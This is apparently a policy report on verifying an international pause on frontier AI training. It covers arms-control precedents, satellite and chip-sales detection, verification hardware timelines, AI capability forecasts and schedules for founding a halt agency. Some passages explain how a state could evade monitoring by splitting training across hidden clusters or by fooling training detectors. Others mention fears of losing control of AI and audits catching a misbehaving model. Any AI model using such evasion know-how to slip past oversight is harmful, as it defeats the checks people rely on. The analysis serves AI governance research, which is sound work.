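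The treaty greatly reduced fallout but didn't stop the development of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and tested more after 1963 than before, and France and China never signed the treaty.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969 without waiting for any other country. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, as soon as it opened for signature in 1972.

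In the early 1970s, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products, and hid much of their expanded biological weapons program inside it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but couldn't prove it.

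Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

The United States took a fairly small risk when it gave up biological weapons. Nixon's advisers thought they had little military value, and the country kept its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that stopped training advanced AI would probably feel much more exposed, because a rival that secretly continued might gain a lasting military advantage.

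### What outsiders can see of AI training

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts checks by how much cooperation they need. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some need special rules for hardware. A pause that began before any agency existed would rely mostly on satellites, spies and sales records, none of which require the suspected country's permission.

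How well these work depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated what a data center would look like from outside if nobody tried to hide it:

| Chips at the site (H100 or equivalent) | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts of constant power use, with unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building |
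| 1,000 | air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |

They cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centers. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A government trying to hide a data center might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000, although they think the larger number would be difficult.

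Sales records can help find chips that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counts worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), this concentration means a verification system would need agreement from fewer parties.

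Outsiders can't see what the chips are computing. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, by power use alone. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data supplied by cooperative cloud companies, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to fool it.

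A cheat could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Twenty of these in different places might do the work of one site with 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart note that a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30 percent more.

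For AI, the closest equivalent to an atmospheric test is a large data center, rather than the training inside it. Governments could use satellites to spot new construction, and probably also to tell whether a large site had shut down completely, since a working one gives off a lot of heat. But they could not use satellites to enforce a rule that let data centers run existing models and banned training new ones. The easiest halt to check from outside would therefore be one of the most expensive, because companies would have to turn off the services they sell.

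### How long the checking tools would take

Some checks could begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could visit known data centers, count the chips and install cameras as soon as governments let them in. These checks would show whether chips had left the building, but not what they were being used for. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and interviews with staff would also need relatively little preparation. Both depend on someone being willing to talk, as Pasechnik was after 17 years.

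Tools that check the computing itself would take longer. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They proposed installing monitoring hardware in each data center to keep a tamper-evident record of its work, and building a separate data center, trusted by both sides, to check that record without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

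| Tool | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at known sites | immediately, with access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Sensors that help distinguish training from other work | under 2 years to develop, then months to years to mass-produce | Scher and Thiergart |
| Sealed monitoring processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including replacing most older chips | Scher and Thiergart |
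| Meters built into chips to count operations | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari, citing earlier research |
| Full checks on data-center computing | 5 years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

These are expert guesses, and most of the equipment doesn't exist yet. The estimates for built-in chip security differ mainly in how quickly new chips would replace old ones. Ansari's figures total five and a half to eight years, compared with two to five for Scher and Thiergart.

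*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a device that would record the data passing in and out of a group of chips, but only as a schematic design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by one type of Nvidia chip. Both methods would require installing equipment inside the data center, so neither would help a government that had to watch from outside.

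Harack (April 2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful about starting with existing technology. Many new AI chips support confidential computing, which lets someone run an agreed test on private data and see only the result. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have already tried this together. But Harack doubts this approach would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, and thinks a more robust system needs a few years of work.

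Governments could save much of this time by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart argue that people inside a data center can often replace technology that isn't ready. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator could switch those chips off and the inspectors could check that they stayed off. An early halt would therefore depend less on finishing the technology than on whether the United States and China would accept such intrusive inspections.

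### Plans that start with national restrictions

*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and three colleagues, sets out one plan for starting a halt before an international agency exists. In the first phase, governments would immediately use their own laws and regulators to restrict dangerous AI development, with the aim of preventing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would create international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from undoing the restrictions. In the third, once people could control AI, they would use it for human benefit.

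Twenty years would be enough to found most of the bodies in the earlier comparisons. Even the OPCW took only about 17 years from the start of its Geneva working group to its first inspections. But national restrictions would have to last until the international institutions were ready, and the nuclear test moratorium lasted less than three years.

The plan would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licenses above 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Its ban starts at a thousand times MIRI's limit, which makes it much easier to check from outside. At the speeds in MIRI's timetable, 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit in 12 days, at a site that satellites would probably miss, while 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. To get there sooner, a cheater would need a much larger site or several hidden ones. But the higher limit would also allow companies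 to train far more capable models.

Scholefield and colleagues would also start with national bodies. They propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of powerful models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Some of the measures could start at once, and governments could adjust the rest as research improved. Several countries already have such institutes, so using them could avoid some of the delay in founding a new agency, though most would still need legal power to stop a company.

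The six-stage path in MIRI's draft agreement puts the halt much later, in the fourth stage. Before then, Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China notify each other before large training runs. The stages have no dates, so frontier training could continue for as long as the first three take.

| Plan | First step | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | labs stop training larger systems | at least 6 months |
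| *A Narrow Path* | national restrictions | meant to hold for 20 years |
| MIRI's staged path | declarations and information sharing | no dates before the halt |

### Cheating, collapse and the length of a pause

The main objection to stopping first is that someone might cheat. Even the fear of cheating could end a pause, because a government that suspected its rival would want to restart before it fell too far behind. The Soviet tests of 1961 suggest another risk. If a pause covered only training, a country could obey it while buying chips, improving its training methods and preparing an enormous run for the day the pause ended.

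Supporters of stopping first can reply that a short pause needs less certainty than a permanent one. A secret project has less time to catch up, and governments know roughly where most of the big data centers are when the pause begins. They might accept a small risk of cheating for a year but not permanently.

Cheating would also get easier as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that would take 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. In the third year, the number would fall below 10,000, the point at which satellites start to miss sites. Limits on AI research could slow this, but several hidden clusters working together could make the problem arrive sooner.

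On these assumptions, outside monitoring might support a pause for a year or two. Sealed processors on existing chips would take one to three years to make, so governments would have to start before the pause or as soon as it began. They would also need inspectors in the largest data centers until the processors were ready.

The argument for a short pause fails if AI is already close to superintelligence. One secret training run of a few months could then be enough to reach it, so governments would need to be nearly certain from the first day that nobody was conducting one. An imperfectly checked pause is safer the further away superintelligence is, but it may also be harder to persuade governments that they need one.

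A short pause may also be of little use. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might greatly reduce the danger but might not leave enough time to learn how to control superintelligence. They want a halt that could last for decades, and satellites and informal promises could not sustain one that long.

But inspections do not have to wait for an agency. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own inspectors to check compliance with the INF Treaty. The United States and China could inspect each other's largest data centers in the same way and hand the work to an international agency later. They would still have to agree on what inspectors could see, which took years in the nuclear and chemical talks, but they would not have to wait for other countries to ratify a treaty.

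## Which routes fit which AI forecasts

If states proposed a halt agency in January 2027 and moved at the speed of the IAEA's founders, its treaty would enter into force in September 2030 and its first inspection rules would follow in early 2034. That might be far too late or early enough, depending on how fast AI advances. Some forecasters expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Three months before making that forecast, one of them gave a 10 percent chance that AI would not take over even programming until 2050 or later.

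### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In April it was forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he thought this 50% likely, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

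By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The ranges around these dates were wide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive by October 2070. For Halstead, the later date was January 2050. All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible.

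On 5 November, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI accounted for most of the speed-up, although human researchers still directed the work.

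Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Even in its most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4 percent.

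Their forecast is July or September 2027 if they extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing promising ideas), and mid-2028 if they extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

Outsiders can't easily check the evidence behind this change. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said the speedup was hard to quantify exactly (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

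Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is the most detailed sceptical reply. It uses OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies, where AI reached 80 percent success only on tasks that would take a person up to about 9 minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 to 41 times longer. That gap amounts to five or six doublings, so at one doubling every four months AI would close it in only about two years. But Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and slower growth could delay the forecast dates by much more.

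The AI blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median dates in July 2026, before METR's study, were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI system. The weaker standard consists of language, mathematics and video-game tests. The stronger one also requires a system to assemble a model car.

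| Forecaster and date | Event | Median or target |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| OpenAI | AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
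| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | general AI, including a robotics test | October 2032 |

There is some reason to discount the late dates. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test of forecasts that look many years ahead, and the forecasters with the earliest dates have changed them. By the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later and expected superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity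 ever builds', expert warns*.

### Which event sets the deadline

A halt on superintelligence has to start before anyone builds a superintelligence, but most of these forecasts are about other milestones, such as an automated coder. An automated coder would speed up programming while people still chose which experiments to run. A halt could begin after that, though its planners would have less time than they expected.

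The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is a better deadline, because a company could use it to develop more advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues mention a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence follows about a year later if AI can keep improving its software without needing more chips. An agency that mainly counted chips might see nothing unusual during that year.

AI could be dangerous without meeting Metaculus's definition of general AI, which includes being able to assemble a model car. AI research is one occupation, so AI could take it over long before it could assemble the car. Someone who accepts Metaculus's date of October 2032 for general AI could still expect automated AI research much earlier.

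A median is also a risky deadline, since the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before it as after. Lifland's August median for an automated coder was January 2030, but under his forecast, a government would have had to be ready by June 2027 to have a 90 percent chance of being in time.

The date when AI reaches a given capability may also differ from the date when humans lose control. According to thezvi, Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. If that happened, even an agency that opened at the start of 2028 would be too late.

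### The calendar from January 2027

Suppose that the starting event for a halt agency takes place on 1 January 2027, and that each stage then takes as long as it did for an older body. The treaty bodies would give these dates:

| Pace of | Starting event | Entry into force | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | San Francisco conference | December 2029 | June 2029, through an interim commission |
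| INTELSAT, interim | American satellite law | end of 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| Organization for Mediation | preparatory office | July 2029 | September 2029 |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech | September 2030 | early 2034 |
| INF Treaty inspections | formal talks | July 2033 | August 2033 |
| ICC | Trinidad and Tobago's request | December 2039 | August 2043 |
| OPCW | Geneva working group | February 2044 | April 2044 |

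Only the INF Treaty and the OPCW come close to providing the inspection powers a halt agency would need from the start. If the agency developed at the IAEA's pace, it would have rules by early 2034, but the IAEA's rules at the equivalent stage covered only small reactors. The agency would not have the power to look for undeclared work until 2070.

Clubs and shortcuts are faster, but for several of them the event counted as the finish is only a document or a meeting. Clubs have no entry-into-force step, and a Security Council decision binds states as soon as the Council adopts it.

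| Pace of | Starting event | Finishing event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW in Syria | US–Russian framework | inspectors in Damascus | mid-January 2027 |
| Iraq commission | Iraq's defeat | first inspection | March 2027 |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Bush's speech | published principles | April 2027 |
| Network of AI institutes | Seoul statement | first meeting | July 2027 |
| INF Treaty inspections | signature | first inspections | late July 2027 |
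| Financial Action Task Force | G7 summit | recommendations | October 2027 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's test | agreed guidelines | June 2028 |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | Council decision | first indictment | September 2028 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Reagan's order | public announcement | June 2031 |

The INF Treaty appears in both tables, six years apart, because the later date includes the negotiations.

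### Changing one assumption at a time

The timeline could arguably start earlier, in 2023. That May, OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence might eventually need something like the IAEA, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of such an agency the following month. The other two changes in this table keep the January 2027 start. One adds two years before serious talks, and the other cuts ratification to six months, about as long as the INF Treaty took.

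| Assumption | WHO pace | IAEA pace | ICC pace | OPCW pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 start | December 2029 | September 2030 | December 2039 | February 2044 |
| May 2023 start | April 2026 | January 2027 | April 2036 | June 2040 |
| Two extra years before talks | December 2031 | September 2032 | December 2041 | February 2046 |
| Ratification in six months | October 2028 | May 2030 | June 2036 | January 2040 |

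The two UN precedents look like worse guides when the count starts in 2023. At the WHO's pace, a treaty would have taken effect in April 2026, and at the IAEA's pace, one would take effect in January 2027, but states have not begun drafting. The 2023 proposals may be more like the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed eleven years before the IAEA existed. The same interval, counted from May 2023, would end in June 2034.

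A two-year delay is plausible. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing covers risk management, model testing and human oversight, according to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*, and neither side has proposed a treaty. But adding two full years to the IAEA's total would count some of the waiting twice, because that total already includes 15 months before a full draft existed. If those 15 months became two years, entry into force would be delayed only until about May 2031.

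Faster ratification would save four years at the OPCW's pace but only four months at the IAEA's. It would help most with the kind of agency that takes longest to negotiate, which even then would not be established until 2040.

An interim body would not make a treaty enter into force sooner, but it could shorten the wait between entry into force and the first inspection. An AI agency that followed the IAEA's schedule could begin work in late 2030 instead of early 2034 if an interim body wrote its inspection rules in advance. The OPCW's Preparatory Commission wrote such rules in advance, but the IAEA's did not.

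Counting from when the main powers agree on what they want brings forward a body with strong inspections more than any other change of assumption. The first INF inspections came 16 months after Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on missile defenses. If a similar concession came in January 2027, inspectors would arrive in May 2028 at that pace, five years earlier than if formal talks began that month. For a body that took as long as the OPCW, counting from the last big American concession in 1991 would move the first inspections from 2044 to early 2033.

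### How much time a company slowdown could buy

Companies could also push back the deadline by slowing development. In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research continued (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). A six-week delay makes very little difference when an international organization takes several years to found.

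Amodei also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). A company with two new models a year would wait an extra four to six months each year. The pause would slow Anthropic much more if it covered every internal model, because METR identified three that the company had finished training between July and October.

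That still might not be enough. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is one year away at the current pace. Companies would have to slow progress to about a third of that pace for a treaty on the WHO's schedule to enter into force first. They would have to slow it to about 15 percent of that pace, and keep it there until August 2033, to wait for inspectors on the full INF schedule.

Voluntary slowdowns cover only the companies that join them, and Amodei says only a law could make everyone comply. The White House accord that six American companies signed in September has earlier deadlines. The signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures could catch a misbehaving model, but they don't limit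 the pace of training.

### What could be ready for each deadline

No treaty body on this calendar would be ready by 1 January 2028. The only precedents that put inspectors on site fast enough are Iraq, Syria and the INF Treaty, if the INF Treaty is counted from its signature. Iraq and Syria admitted trained inspectors under threat of force, and nobody could force the United States or China to do the same. A deal between those two countries that followed the INF schedule would have to be signed by early June 2027. A chip club could tighten its export rules by January 2028, but the big data centers would keep running. Anyone who takes the 2027 forecasts seriously therefore has to consider a pause that begins before an agency exists.

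A UN body that took as long to set up as the WHO could just about exist by 2030, but it would have no right to enter data centers. Strong inspections would be possible by then if the United States or China made the decisive concession by about September 2028 and the other accepted it. That schedule would be much more believable if an interim body started training inspectors in 2027, because very few people know how to inspect a data center.

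A 2035 deadline leaves enough time for two governments that start out disagreeing to agree on a treaty. If they followed the INF Treaty's schedule, they would have to open formal talks by June 2028. A body on the IAEA's schedule could also start by 2035, but with weak powers.

If dangerous AI arrives only in 2050, there is time for all the routes, including a treaty negotiated as slowly as the chemical weapons ban. But to have a strong inspectorate with nearly universal membership by then, states following the OPCW's schedule would have to begin by October 2032, less than six years after January 2027.

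### Whether AI could speed up the founding

Past timelines may be a poor guide if AI changes how long it takes to set up an international organization. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Diplomats with similar help could compare drafts and test inspection rules in simulation. Engineers could spend less time designing monitoring equipment, which could take years without AI.

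Using AI to draft the treaty would save little time. The WHO's founders wrote their text in four months, so skipping that stage would move entry into force only from December 2029 to August 2029. The INF negotiators wrote theirs in ten months, after waiting more than five years for the two governments' aims to converge. AI cannot decide for China whether to admit American inspectors, and China would have good reason to distrust a monitoring system designed by an American model.

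The gains in verification could be larger, since engineering is a bottleneck there. But factories would still have to make the equipment, and someone would have to install it. AI able to design a secure monitoring system in weeks would probably also be close to doing AI research on its own, so its help would arrive near the deadline.

AI could also speed things up by frightening governments. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Such a shock might well shorten the long wait before serious talks. But the durations for the WHO and the IAEA already include the effects of a world war and the atomic bomb, so subtracting more time for a shock would partly double-count its effect.

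The shock also has to come early enough. If it came in July 2027 and produced the decisive concession at once, inspectors would be on site in November 2028 at the INF pace. That would be well before a 2030 deadline but too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027. So far, neither the attack on Hugging Face nor METR's study has led to negotiations on inspections.

### The cost of founding in haste

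For people who find the later forecasts more convincing, the bigger danger is a badly designed agency, because treaties are hard to amend. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its board, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

AI progress would quickly make some drafting mistakes worse. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a fixed training limit written in 2027 would by 2035 allow models that would have needed about 6,500 times the limit in 2027. Drafters could correct for this by making the limit easy to lower, but that would give a new agency great power over an industry it barely knows.

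Haste could also let the leading companies write the rules. According to AIAIAI.FYI, White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. If a halt began in 2028 but AI would not have become dangerous until 2050, people would lose two decades of better medicines and other benefits. An agency founded on a forecast for 2027 could lose support by 2029 if nothing dramatic had happened.

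Supporters of an early start can reply that founding an agency does not commit anyone to a permanent halt. States could give it temporary powers and renew them only if the danger still looked real. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their 1972 missile freeze to five years. In the meantime, the agency could train inspectors and test its methods. If the late forecasts proved right, its members would have spent some money and diplomatic effort sooner than necessary.

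Temporary terms can keep one country dominant for years, as INTELSAT's interim terms did for the United States. Temporary powers could also expire just as governments grew tired of paying for them. Still, an expiry date seems to protect against bad design better than waiting does, because governments cannot restart a negotiation each time forecasts change. The same forecasters moved their dates by several years within 2026.

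thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than 2027, and also bad if it fails when the crucial events come later. A short agreement between Washington and Beijing to inspect each other's largest data centers, with an expiry date and a promise to negotiate something wider, would come closest to meeting both conditions. It would still need the concession that neither government has made.
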